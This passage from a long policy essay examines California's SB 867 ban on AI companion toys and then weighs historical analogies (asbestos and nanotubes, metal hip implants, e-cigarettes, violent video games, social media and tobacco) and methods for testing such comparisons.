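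Appearance and marketing still matter because the ban covers only toys, which could cause disputes over what counts as one. Daily Voice reports that a coalition of child safety groups found many Amazon listings that promoted AI toys for children as young as three but showed age settings of 16 to 18. An earlier version of the bill defined a toy by what its manufacturer had designed or intended it for. The final definition also includes how a product is marketed, so an age setting alone shouldn't exempt a stuffed bunny from the ban.

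Memory could cause disputes too. Miko 3 forgot a researcher's favourite colour as soon as he mentioned it, though in another mode it could remember such details for a few prompts. Its manufacturer might argue that a robot with so little memory can't sustain a relationship, and a parent could answer that the robot still presents itself as a best friend every day. Hello Barbie might have met much of the definition in 2015 because it remembered conversations for weeks, but a court would have to decide whether choosing from prepared lines is adaptive enough.

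### From teenagers' phones to small children's toys

Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued for it in a statement included in the committee's analysis. He cited the death of Sewell Setzer, the teenager in the Garcia case, and warned that "this same technology is being put into toys". The children's group Fairplay made a similar argument in its 2025 advisory. It claimed that the toys generally run on AI models that have already harmed children and teenagers, according to the Mining Journal's *Advocates warn parents about AI toys* (2025).

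The two cases match in some ways and differ in others.

| | Teenagers with chatbot apps | Small children with AI toys | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | LLMs built mainly for adults | Often the same LLMs with added filters | Largely |
| Long conversations | Safeguards can weaken | Safeguards weakened in some tested toys | Yes, for some toys |
| Attachment | Strong, sometimes romantic | Affection, with unknown long-term effects | Partly |
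| Evidence of harm | Deaths and self-harm described in lawsuits | Mostly unsuitable answers to adult testers | No |
| Supervision | Often none | A parent may overhear, though not always at bedtime | Partly |
| Understanding | Can usually grasp that it is software | May not | No |

The argument is strongest where it concerns the software. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and PIRG found the same weakness when it tested Kumma and, later, two other toys. Any product built on such a model may have this weakness, whatever it looks like.

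The comparison with companion chatbots is weaker as a prediction of the harm. Padilla calls these chatbots "proven" to be dangerous for minors, but the Garcia case settled before any court decided what had caused Sewell's death. A teenager's death after a romantic attachment to a chatbot is also limited evidence of how a talking bear would affect a four-year-old. Her risks are more likely to resemble those the Cambridge researchers worry about, such as telling a toy that she is sad and getting no comfort from it or from an adult.

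Some of the differences make toys more worrying. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) argues that young children are less able than teenagers to protect themselves and may come to trust a toy as they trust their caregivers. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument about young children, and it doesn't depend on whether any teenager has come to harm.

SB 867 bans the toys but not the phone apps, although the deaths that Padilla and the committee cited involved apps. Parents can't buy their 15-year-old daughter a bear with a companion chatbot inside, but the Act doesn't stop her from using similar software on her phone.

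The bill's supporters combined two comparisons, which explains this apparent inconsistency. They took the harms from the companion comparison and the standard of safety from the toy comparison. People expect a company to show that a toy is safe before selling it, but they haven't generally expected this of an app. In his office's release *New Study of AI Toys Highlights Need for Padilla's Proposed Moratorium*, Senator Steve Padilla wanted sales to stop until the toys "are proven safe for kids". In a later release, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, he said that parents rely on safety laws for their children's toys and that the technology inside should meet the same standards.

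### Is the ban too broad?

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepts that chatbots may harm minors but opposed the bill. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), it objects that the bill would ban a toy with good filters and parental controls on the same terms as one with none, so companies would have no reason to compete on safety. It points out that California normally regulates toys by identifying a hazard and setting a standard for it, as with toxic substances, instead of banning a whole category. It also expects the pause to leave lawmakers no closer to a standard in 2031, with less help from manufacturers.

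The foundation also argues from the toy comparison, but it asks for a test that a well-made toy could pass, whereas Padilla demanded proof of safety before sale. Such a test is difficult to set because California limits the lead in a toy but not what a toy may say in an hour's conversation.

In March 2026, the foundation was responding to an earlier version that covered products for anyone under 18. It thought that version would apply to tutoring tools and learning platforms. Legislators later lowered the age to 16 and limited the ban to physical products. The ban should therefore no longer cover tutoring websites, though it might still cover tutoring robots.

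Supporters of the bill addressed some of these points, though not in direct reply to the foundation. Children Now, the bill's sponsor, wrote to the committee that the pause wouldn't discourage innovation and would give experts time to develop safety standards. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, wrote that the bill doesn't prohibit educational technology or ordinary interactive toys. That is true of a toy that only drills spelling, but the law has no exclusion for education, so a friendly robot that teaches spelling, remembers the child and asks about her day could still be illegal.

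The Civil Justice Association of California also thought the definition of a toy was too vague, and the California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew a product broke the law. The bill's final text contains no such condition. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1.

Each side can cite PIRG's 2026 results. Kumma's improvement supports the foundation's view that manufacturers can make these toys safer, although FoloToy acted only after bad publicity and the loss of its access to OpenAI's models. The Alilo bunny supports the case for a pause, because it again gave explicit answers a year after its maker promised a rigorous review. SB 867 treats the two toys alike. A standard based on hour-long test conversations could distinguish them, but a standard for attachment would be much harder to write. The Act doesn't require anyone to write either standard before 2031.

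## What earlier technology disputes show about borrowed comparisons

California's lawmakers chose their comparisons for AI toys before anyone could know which would best predict the harm. People had the same problem in earlier disputes over carbon nanotubes, metal hip implants, e-cigarettes, violent video games and social media, but researchers have since had time to measure how well some of those comparisons predicted harm.

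### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

A carbon nanotube is a tiny cylinder of carbon atoms. Manufacturers put nanotubes in batteries, wind turbine blades and sports equipment because they are strong and conduct electricity. Early investors tended to assume that nanotubes were no more dangerous than graphite, the form of carbon in pencils. Toxicologists noticed that some were long, thin and needle-like, like asbestos fibres. According to LawAI, people in early debates about nanotechnology also compared it with genetically modified organisms, but that comparison was little help in working out what a fibre does inside a lung.

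The graphite comparison, based on chemistry, suggested that nanotubes would behave like ordinary carbon dust. The asbestos comparison was based on shape and included an explanation of the harm. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow small particles and clear them away, but they can't fully swallow a long fibre. If the fibre doesn't dissolve either, it stays in the tissue and causes lasting inflammation. Many years later this can lead to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. If the asbestos comparison is right, long, straight nanotubes should be dangerous and short or tangled ones much less so, whereas if the graphite comparison is right, length shouldn't matter.

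In 2008 researchers tested the comparison between carbon nanotubes and asbestos by injecting long and short fibres of both into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles the one around the lungs. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a later review by members of the same team, reports that long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos. Short asbestos and short, tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. The experiment therefore supported the comparison for long nanotubes but not for short, tangled ones.

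The study was only a pilot, and it found inflammation rather than cancer. Osmond-McLeod, Poland and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres* that a fibre must also last in the body to be dangerous, and that researchers had only recently begun to check whether nanotubes do. Durability was still part of the neutral analogy, like the question of whether a child knows that the talking bear's feelings are pretend.

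Evidence of cancer in animals came later. *Use of preclinical models for malignant pleural mesothelioma* reports that 10 to 25 percent of mice developed mesothelioma after researchers injected long nanotubes into their chests, compared with 9 percent of mice injected with asbestos. In another experiment, 16 percent of rats had mesothelioma about two years after researchers delivered nanotubes to their lungs through the windpipe.

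Regulators disagreed about how far to extend these results. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (2017) classed one product, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify any other nanotube. The European Union instead classified tubes by shape. According to ECHA's *Highlights from March RAC and SEAC meetings* (2022), the EU chemicals agency's risk committee agreed to class multi-walled tubes of certain dimensions as substances that may cause cancer when inhaled. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) made this classification binding from 1 May 2026 for tubes at least 5 micrometres long and between 30 nanometres and 3 micrometres wide.

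The business group JBCE objected that the chemistry of nanotubes is "completely different" from that of asbestos, and wanted a milder classification that covered only MWCNT-7. The chemistry does differ, but this matters only if it changes a step in the explanation of how fibres cause harm, such as how long a fibre lasts. The Commission considered the objections but didn't find them strong enough to cast doubt on the committee's analysis.

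NIA, an association of nanotechnology companies, supports the classification but wants any further restrictions to cover only fibres shorter than 100 micrometres, which it considers the most relevant to inhalation. The mouse experiments can't show whether that is right, because the researchers put the fibres directly into the animals' bodies.

### Hip implants and their ancestors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses comparison as an official test for medical devices. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company can sell a device in the United States after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as a *predicate*. The stricter route, premarket approval, requires clinical data. When Congress set up the system in 1976, it intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval but temporarily let them use 510(k). At the end of 2012, 19 types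 of high-risk device could still use 510(k).

In July 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, without a clinical study. The agency accepted that the device was a variation on earlier metal-on-metal hips, which suggested that it would work about as well as they had. It could instead have regarded the ASR XL as a new high-risk device whose performance nobody could predict without a trial.

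Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the chain of predicates behind that decision through 95 devices and more than five decades. A finding of equivalence means only that a device is no less safe and effective than its predicate. The predicate may have passed by comparison with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, many of which nobody had assessed for safety. A company can also cite parts of several earlier devices, even if no one has tested those parts together.

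Small differences add up along such a chain. If each new device keeps 95 percent of its predecessor's design, about 60 percent of the original is left after 10 steps (0.95¹⁰) and about 21 percent after 30. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how the FDA has come to clear greatly altered and even novel devices in this way.

Toys could go through the same process. A doll with a pull string is much like an ordinary doll, and a doll that plays recorded phrases from a chip is much like the pull-string doll. Hello Barbie also played recorded lines, but software chose them. The talking bear works much like Hello Barbie, except that an LLM writes the lines. Each step looks small, but a manufacturer could combine them to argue that the bear is equivalent to a silent doll.

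The ASR XL's predecessors weren't especially reassuring either. *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* explains that surgeons had largely replaced early metal-on-metal hips with metal-on-plastic ones, because fewer of the metal-on-plastic hips needed another operation early on. Metal-on-metal hips came back into favour after the plastic turned out to wear away over about 15 years.

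National registries, which record how implants perform after surgery, found the problem with the new hip, the ASR XL. *Framing the failure of medical implants* recounts that the Australian registry reported high rates of repeat surgery in 2007 for a related version, the ASR resurfacing implant. The registry also reported high rates for the ASR XL two months after the FDA cleared it. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13 percent of patients with an ASR XL needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

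DePuy recalled the ASR hips worldwide in August 2010. By then about 93,000 patients had one, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Recalling a hip is much harder than recalling a toy. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg warns of patients who face a second, third or fourth operation. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements until 2016.

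The ASR XL is one famous failure, but *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Companies had recalled 11.4 percent of them by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were about 9 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. But 94 percent of devices cited only predicates with no ongoing recalls.

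*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked only at the most serious recalls. Of 127 recalled devices whose predicates the researchers could identify, 44 percent had relied on a predicate with a serious recall of its own. Devices descended from such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall as devices descended from matched predicates that had no serious recall. A flaw could pass from a predicate to its descendants, but some kinds of device may also be harder to make safely, so that both would tend to fail.

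Stricter checks before sale have limits too. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports on 193 high-risk devices that had received premarket approval. Most features of the devices and of the studies behind their approval were not significantly associated with later recalls. Testing the ASR XL in patients before sale might have prevented a lot of harm, but someone would still have had to track problems with it afterward.

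### E-cigarettes as medicines or tobacco

When e-cigarettes reached the United States, the FDA stopped shipments at the border. It compared e-cigarettes to medicines that deliver nicotine, such as inhalers for quitting smoking, so companies would have to prove them safe and effective before selling them. The sellers wanted their products classed with tobacco, because cigarettes had never had to pass that test.

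The comparison with nicotine inhalers also implied that e-cigarettes would help smokers quit and do them little harm, while the comparison with cigarettes implied that they would get teenagers addicted and damage users' lungs.

A federal appeals court decided the legal question in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010) without choosing between those predictions. It held that the FDA could regulate e-cigarettes as medicines only if sellers claimed a therapeutic use. Otherwise they were tobacco products, because a 2009 law defined these as products "made or derived from tobacco", and the nicotine came from tobacco leaves.

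Going by the nicotine's origin fit the law Congress had written, but it was a poor way to judge harm. Some companies later switched to synthetic nicotine, which the legal definition of a tobacco product didn't cover until Congress changed it in 2022, although the switch makes little difference to the person inhaling it. The ruling also left most e-cigarettes outside both sets of federal product rules for more than five years, until the FDA extended its tobacco rules to them in 2016.

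The later evidence doesn't fully fit either comparison. In a 2018 review, the US National Academies found conclusive evidence that smokers who switch completely to e-cigarettes take in less of many toxic substances. It also found substantial evidence that young people who use e-cigarettes are more likely to try ordinary ones, though some of these young people might have tried smoking anyway.

In a British trial of 886 smokers, published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues found that 18 percent of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 9.9 percent of those given products such as nicotine patches and gum. But among those who had quit, 80 percent of the e-cigarette group were still using their assigned product, compared with 9 percent of the other group. This continued use may disappoint someone who thinks of e-cigarettes as a treatment, while someone who compares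 them with cigarettes may call the result a success.

Estimates of how much safer e-cigarettes are than smoking remain rough. Public Health England, then a government agency, said in 2015 that e-cigarettes were around 95 percent less harmful. The figure drew heavily on scores from a panel of a dozen experts, and *The Lancet* criticised it as poorly supported. Most of the danger plausibly disappears when nothing burns, but few people have used e-cigarettes for as long as smoking usually takes to cause lung cancer.

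American health officials counted about 2,800 people who died or went to hospital in the 2019 wave of lung injuries, and many news reports blamed "vaping". Most of the patients had vaped cannabis products, and investigators came to suspect mainly vitamin E acetate, an oil that suppliers had added to those products. Anyone who put all vaping products in one reference class would have blamed nicotine e-cigarettes for harm that came mostly from something else.

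### Violent video games and fairy tales

In 2005 California passed a law against selling or renting violent video games to children. The state compared the games to sexual material, which the Supreme Court had let states keep from minors since 1968. The games industry compared them to books and films. California's lawyers predicted that the games would make children more aggressive, while the industry's comparison implied that they would do no more harm than violent stories always had.

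In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that children have long read violent stories. Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven, for example, and birds peck out the eyes of Cinderella's stepsisters. He also listed earlier media that people had blamed for corrupting the young, including cheap novels, films, comic books and television.

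Scalia used this comparison mainly to show that the United States had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, a legal point that would hold even if some of the stories were harmful. He addressed harm separately. The state's main expert, the psychologist Craig Anderson, had found that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violent television, and had reported similar effects from cartoons. Scalia thought the studies showed at best a correlation. California had to justify restricting speech, so it lost without anyone having to prove the games harmless.

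Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law should be struck down, but because it was too vague. He warned against assuming that new technology is "fundamentally the same as some older thing with which we are familiar". He argued that a reader only imagines a killing, while a video game player carries one out on a realistic screen and may do so for hours. Scalia answered that books had let readers choose how the plot goes since at least 1969. Alito had identified a real difference, but research is needed to show whether it makes players more aggressive.

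Researchers still disagree, mostly about how small the effect is. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Anderson and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.19 between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour. Christopher Ferguson's 2015 meta-analysis of studies of children and teenagers put it at 0.06. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in aggression associated with playing violent games, about 3.6 percent on Anderson's estimate and 0.4 percent on Ferguson's. Neither correlation shows on its own that the games cause aggression.

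Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) published their analysis plan in advance to limit the influence of researchers' expectations. They asked about 1,000 British teenagers which games they played, used official ratings to judge how violent the games were, and asked parents or carers about the teenagers' behaviour. They found no link between violent games and behaviour. Scalia compared games with older media mainly to make a historical point, but the comparison has also held up fairly well on the size of the effect.

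### Social media and chatbots as tobacco

In the 1990s almost every American state sued the tobacco industry, and the settlements cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey said in March 2026 that the technology industry's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived. He was referring to social media companies, which had just lost verdicts worth $375 million. Stan argues that lawyers are now using the same approach against AI companies, in suits such as Florida's against OpenAI.

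People have compared social media to tobacco, and also to radio and television, which worried parents too. If social media is like tobacco, it should injure people who use it as intended, heavier use should do more damage, and the companies should turn out to have known about the harm. Worry about social media should instead fade as people get used to it if radio is the better comparison.

The prediction about companies has the most support. In 2006 a federal judge found that cigarette makers had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and had designed cigarettes to keep people addicted. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. In that research, 32 percent of teenage girls who had felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook had not published the research, and, like a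 cigarette company, it earned more when people used its product more.

Those documents are much better evidence of what Facebook knew than of Instagram's effects. The girls were reporting their own impressions, and Facebook replied that on most other problems more teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. A company can hide evidence even when it is weak. The tobacco companies' secrecy was so damaging because outside researchers had already shown that smoking kills.

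The evidence against smoking included a clear relation between dose and harm. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors in the 1950s and found that deaths from lung cancer rose steadily with the amount smoked. The heaviest smokers died of it at more than 20 times the rate of nonsmokers. Nobody has found a comparable relation for social media. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their wellbeing.

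An average can hide serious harm to a few people, and surveys like these don't show what causes what. Experiments have found small effects. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, the participants' wellbeing improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is some evidence of harm, but far less than doctors had against cigarettes by the 1960s.

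It is also unclear what would count as a dose of time online. Every cigarette delivers much the same smoke, but an hour online can mean messages from a grandmother or videos about starving oneself. In a 2017 survey of about 120,000 English 15-year-olds, Przybylski and Weinstein found that moderate screen users had higher wellbeing than light or heavy users. Light smokers, by contrast, don't have healthier lungs than nonsmokers.

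The same doubt applies to chatbots. In the trials by Zhao, Kirk and their colleagues, the heaviest users didn't benefit most from a break, and the warmest chatbot didn't create the strongest attachment. Chatbots could still be addictive for some people, but these results don't look like the effects of a toxic substance, which simply increase with the dose. A company can also change how a chatbot behaves, as FoloToy did with Kumma, whereas no cigarette maker found a way to make smoking safe.

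The tobacco comparison gives investigators good reason to ask for internal documents and to distrust a company's own account of its product, but no estimate of how many users are harmed or how much use is too much.

### Orben's cycle of alarm

People who compare social media to radio can point to a long record of similar worries. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned about 44 million radios by then, up from 17 million in 1932. People had worried about addiction to novels in the eighteenth century, and ancient Greek philosophers had worried about writing.

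Orben thinks these alarms go through four stages. First, people see a new technology spreading among children and connect it with a social problem they already worry about. Next, politicians gain attention by promising to act but leave scientists to find an answer. Scientists then start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory that would let them use what earlier researchers learned about radio or television. By the time they make progress, attention has moved to a newer technology.

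Her best evidence for the third stage is that research on each technology has followed a similar course. Researchers begin by asking whether a technology harms children in general. Later they ask which children it affects, what content matters and whether children who are already troubled use it more. They reached some of these questions about film in the 1930s and had to start again with television. Research on chatbots has moved in a similar order, from average effects on all users to the effects of particular designs on particular people.

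Politicians have sometimes acted before researchers got that far. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped get them restricted. Teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed television and video games. Orben adds that politicians may find it easier to attack comic books than to deal with poverty or bad schools.

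Orben's argument doesn't support using this history to dismiss each new alarm, as some people do. She writes that evidence didn't relieve people's fears in any of these cases, and that society "simply moves on". If so, some of the questions were never answered, and we can't tell from the record how many of the alarms were false. Radio drama probably did little harm, but the fact that parents stopped worrying about it is weak evidence of that.

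Even if every past alarm about new media had been false, that wouldn't show that the next one is false. Suppose there had been ten such alarms, all mistaken. If the safety officer started with the prior she used for the bear, one case of each outcome, she would still put the chance that the eleventh alarm is right at 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. That might justify a minor precaution against a serious harm. The estimate also assumes that the eleventh technology is like the other ten, but unlike a radio, an AI product can reply to someone who confides in it.

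Lists of past panics are also biased, because we stop calling an alarm a panic once it turns out to be right. Lists that include the alarm over comic books rarely include the early warnings about cigarettes or asbestos. Adding those warnings would bring in more true alarms, although it might mix risks that have little in common.

Orben doesn't recommend waiting for certainty, citing David Collingridge's 1980 argument that by the time we understand a technology's harms, it has usually become too entrenched to control easily. But she also has doubts about the precautionary principle, which makes a company prove its product harmless before people may use it. Applying it can mean ignoring the product's benefits. California's ban on AI toys follows much the same principle. Orben suggests that policy on new technology may always be something of a gamble.

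Orben has published some of the lowest estimates of the harm from screens, so she has her own position in this debate. Her historical account convincingly shows how badly researchers have used earlier work, but they still have to measure the effects of chatbots directly.

### What separated useful comparisons from misleading ones

Each comparison in these disputes supported its conclusion only if certain assumptions were true. Those assumptions differed from one comparison to another, and people checked them in only some cases.

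| Comparison | What had to be true | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes and asbestos | Long, durable fibres injure tissue because of their shape | Toxicologists, by comparing long and short fibres in animals |
| New hips and older hips | Changes to the design don't make the joint fail sooner | Registries, after surgeons had implanted it |
| E-cigarettes and tobacco | For the law, the nicotine comes from tobacco; for health, the vapour harms people as smoke does | The court checked the first; researchers later found much of the second doubtful |
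| Violent games and fairy tales | For the law, violent stories for children have a long history; for health, players react much as readers do | The court checked the first; researchers still dispute the second |
| Social media and tobacco | Companies hide what they know, and more use causes more harm | Leaks and lawsuits support the first for some companies; the second remains open |

The asbestos comparison was the most useful because it included a cause that researchers could test. They could vary the length of the nanotubes and see whether the harm changed too. This link between length and harm is the kind that Hesse and Bartha ask for. If short nanotubes had done as much damage as long ones, toxicologists would have had to look for another explanation.

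When the FDA compared artificial hips, it checked whether two devices were similar enough without determining which features kept a hip from failing. The comparison replaced a clinical trial, so nobody had to identify those features before patients received the implants.

People also made mistakes when they took a comparison that worked for one purpose and used it for another. *Sottera* was a reasonable reading of a statute, but it did not address whether e-cigarettes harm the lungs. The leaked Instagram research supports the tobacco comparison on what a company knew, but a careless reader may also assume that Instagram is about as dangerous as smoking. Parents could make the same mistake with a talking bear if a court called it a toy under a sales law and they took this to mean that it was safe.

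The timing of the evidence also mattered. The mouse experiment came early enough to influence how companies handled nanotubes, although the European classification didn't apply until 18 years later. Registry data revealed the problems with the ASR hip within a few years, but by then the harm was expensive and painful to undo. An unsuitable remark from a toy is also hard to undo, though the manufacturer can change the software overnight.

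### Why remembered disputes are a poor sample

These five disputes can't show how often comparisons mislead people. They are well known because they involved serious injuries, large sums of money or the Supreme Court. People rarely write histories of disputes that ended quietly, or of comparisons that nobody disputed because they worked.

By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 11.4 percent of the 35,176 medical devices cleared by comparison. A person who knows only about the ASR hip, a notorious implant, might conclude that such clearances usually end badly. The recall rate is a much better starting point than that one case, although some of the devices that weren't recalled may have faults that nobody has noticed.

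Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how well people chose their comparisons. Now that we know long nanotubes cause tumours in mice, shape seems the obvious feature to compare, and the people who compared nanotubes to graphite look careless. In 2000 a sensible chemist could have defended either view. To measure how well people choose comparisons, a researcher would need to record their choices and predictions before the results came in, including for products that turned out to be unremarkable. Nobody kept such a record for these five disputes.

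Someone arguing about AI toys can also choose whichever precedent suits them. A manufacturer will mention comic books and an anxious parent will mention cigarettes, and both precedents are real. Neither comparison is much use until the person making it explains what the toy shares with the older product that would make it cause, or not cause, the same harm.

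## Methods for choosing and checking comparisons

A parent who compares AI toys to cigarettes, or a manufacturer who compares them to comic books, can check the comparison before acting on it. Historians, psychologists, forecasters and toxicologists have developed ways to do this. The evidence for their methods ranges from a few stories to tests on hundreds of chemicals.

### Listing likenesses, differences and unknowns

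In early 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford announced a crash programme to vaccinate every American, but the pandemic never came. According to History News Network, officials stopped the vaccinations after two months because of reports that 500 people had developed a paralysing nerve disease after the injection and that more than 30 of them had died.

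In 1976, health officials had good reason to think of the 1918 flu, but many of its victims had died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors could now treat with antibiotics. Laboratories also couldn't determine how deadly the new virus was.

Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar who studied the vaccination programme, later wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) with the historian Ernest May. The book gives officials a routine to follow before they act on a remembered case. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes the routine's main steps. Officials write down what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone brings up an earlier case, they list how it resembles the present one and how it differs. May advised a group that couldn't find at least three of each to keep talking. A NASA outline on using history in decisions contains much the same steps.

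Neustadt and May also wanted officials to put odds on the outcomes they expected. Two advisers might agree that a pandemic is "possible", but if one puts the chance at 2 percent and the other at 30, they will probably ask each other why. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May call this Alexander's Question, after Russell Alexander, a public health expert who raised it in 1976.

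The book's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise American air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and Donato writes that this comparison helped persuade Kennedy not to order one. They dropped less useful comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. But the crisis happened 24 years before the book came out, so the team's success can't show that written lists help. Neustadt and May chose their cases knowing how each had ended, and had no similar group of officials working without such a routine for comparison.

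Like most rules based on counting, May's rule of three can also be met with irrelevant features. The talking bear's ears, nose and washing label, for example, would pass as three likenesses to a doll. The lists are more useful if each entry also states how the feature affects the harm in question.

### Using several source cases

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, warned that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous, and credited Neustadt and May with making the same point. A person may also keep thinking in terms of an analogy despite knowing exactly where it fails.

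Teachers often compare blood vessels to household pipes. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) reports how this comparison limited medical students' explanations of blood flow. The students knew that blood vessels stretch, and most had heard a full account of what opposes blood flow. Yet when questioned, they tended to explain all of that opposition as the resistance of a pipe, which depends mainly on the pipe's width. If they considered stretching, they thought it mattered only because it widened the vessel.

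Students also compared a failing heart to an overstretched balloon. A failing heart does get bigger, so they concluded that stretching had made it fail. In fact, the heart gets bigger in response to failing.

Spiro and colleagues found that warnings from teachers and textbooks didn't prevent such mistakes, because over time students remembered the analogy and forgot its limits. They recommend adding a second analogy that supplies what the first leaves out or gets wrong. For example, teachers compare the tiny units that pull inside a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. The oars illustrate well how the units pull, but the comparison wrongly suggests that the units pull in unison and can get tangled. It also leaves out the fact that a muscle fibre gets thinner as it lengthens. Adding a comparison to a woven finger trap, which narrows when pulled, would help students understand this.

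Someone judging the talking bear could likewise compare its body to a doll's, its conversation to a companion app's and its microphone to a baby monitor's. Spiro and colleagues admit that extra analogies give people more to keep in mind. Their muscle example illustrates the method but does not test whether students who learn this way make fewer mistakes.

A related method is to compare two cases that teach the same lesson. In a study published in 2000, Leigh Thompson, Dedre Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein gave management students two negotiation cases that shared a principle. Some students wrote advice for the person in each case, while others compared the cases and worked out the principle. In a later face-to-face negotiation, the students who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the principle.

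*Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner) similarly found that teams that studied the two cases separately did no better than teams with no training. *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) found that comparing two negotiations also helped people recall past events with the same structure, including events from their own lives. The students who failed to connect the fortress with the tumour showed that people rarely make such connections without help.

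These are much better tests than the Cuban missile crisis, but the researchers had chosen cases that shared a sound principle, and a parent who picks her own two cases may not. If she compares a doll with a stuffed rabbit, she may become more confident that soft toys are safe without asking what the bear will say.

### Structured analogies

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) describes a method for turning comparisons with past cases into a forecast. Experts list past cases that resemble the present one, rate how similar each is, and match each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present case. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers, for example by choosing the outcome matched to the case they rated most similar. Because the experts don't make the forecast themselves, they can't ignore an inconvenient case at the last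 step.

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide.

| How the experts made their forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, by experts who thought of two or more cases and had direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The method helped, but more than half of the forecasts made with it were still wrong. The 60 percent figure may reflect the experts' knowledge as much as the method, since people with direct experience of a similar conflict probably knew more to begin with. Experts who worked together did no better than those who worked alone.

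Experts who feel sure of a forecast may see no need for these methods, but in another study of conflicts, experts' confidence was clearly no sign that they were right. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that unaided experts were right in 28 percent of 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41 percent of 35 low-confidence ones. With so few forecasts, the gap could be due to chance.

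The method still depends on which cases people accept and how they record the outcomes. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the "global warming alarm". They collected earlier alarms about harm from human activity and kept the 26 that met their criteria. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but disputed how they had coded the two cases he knew about.

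One of these was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Green and Armstrong had coded the warnings about it as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon in the home prevents cancer. Gelman, who had worked on radon for years, wrote that experts generally believe it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong also coded government policy on radon as harmful, though the policy consisted largely of advice to test houses and fix the worst ones. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that they hadn't coded any of the 26 forecasts as accurate.

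A mechanical rule can't correct a skewed list of cases, because it only processes the outcomes people enter. The word "alarm" may also have skewed the list by bringing false alarms to mind, much as lists of past panics leave out the early warnings about cigarettes. Two people with opposing views could code the cases separately, without knowing what the forecast was for, and publish their disagreements, but they would still need a fair list.

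### Weighting cases by similarity

Choosing the outcome of the closest case wastes what people know about the others. Another method uses all the cases but gives the more similar ones more influence. If sᵢ is the similarity of case i to the new product and yᵢ is its outcome, the estimate is:

Σ(sᵢ × yᵢ) / Σsᵢ

The Σ means a sum over all the cases. The safety officer could rate how similar each kind of product is to the talking bear on a scale from 0 to 1, then apply the formula to her three invented rates of serious harm per 100,000 users.

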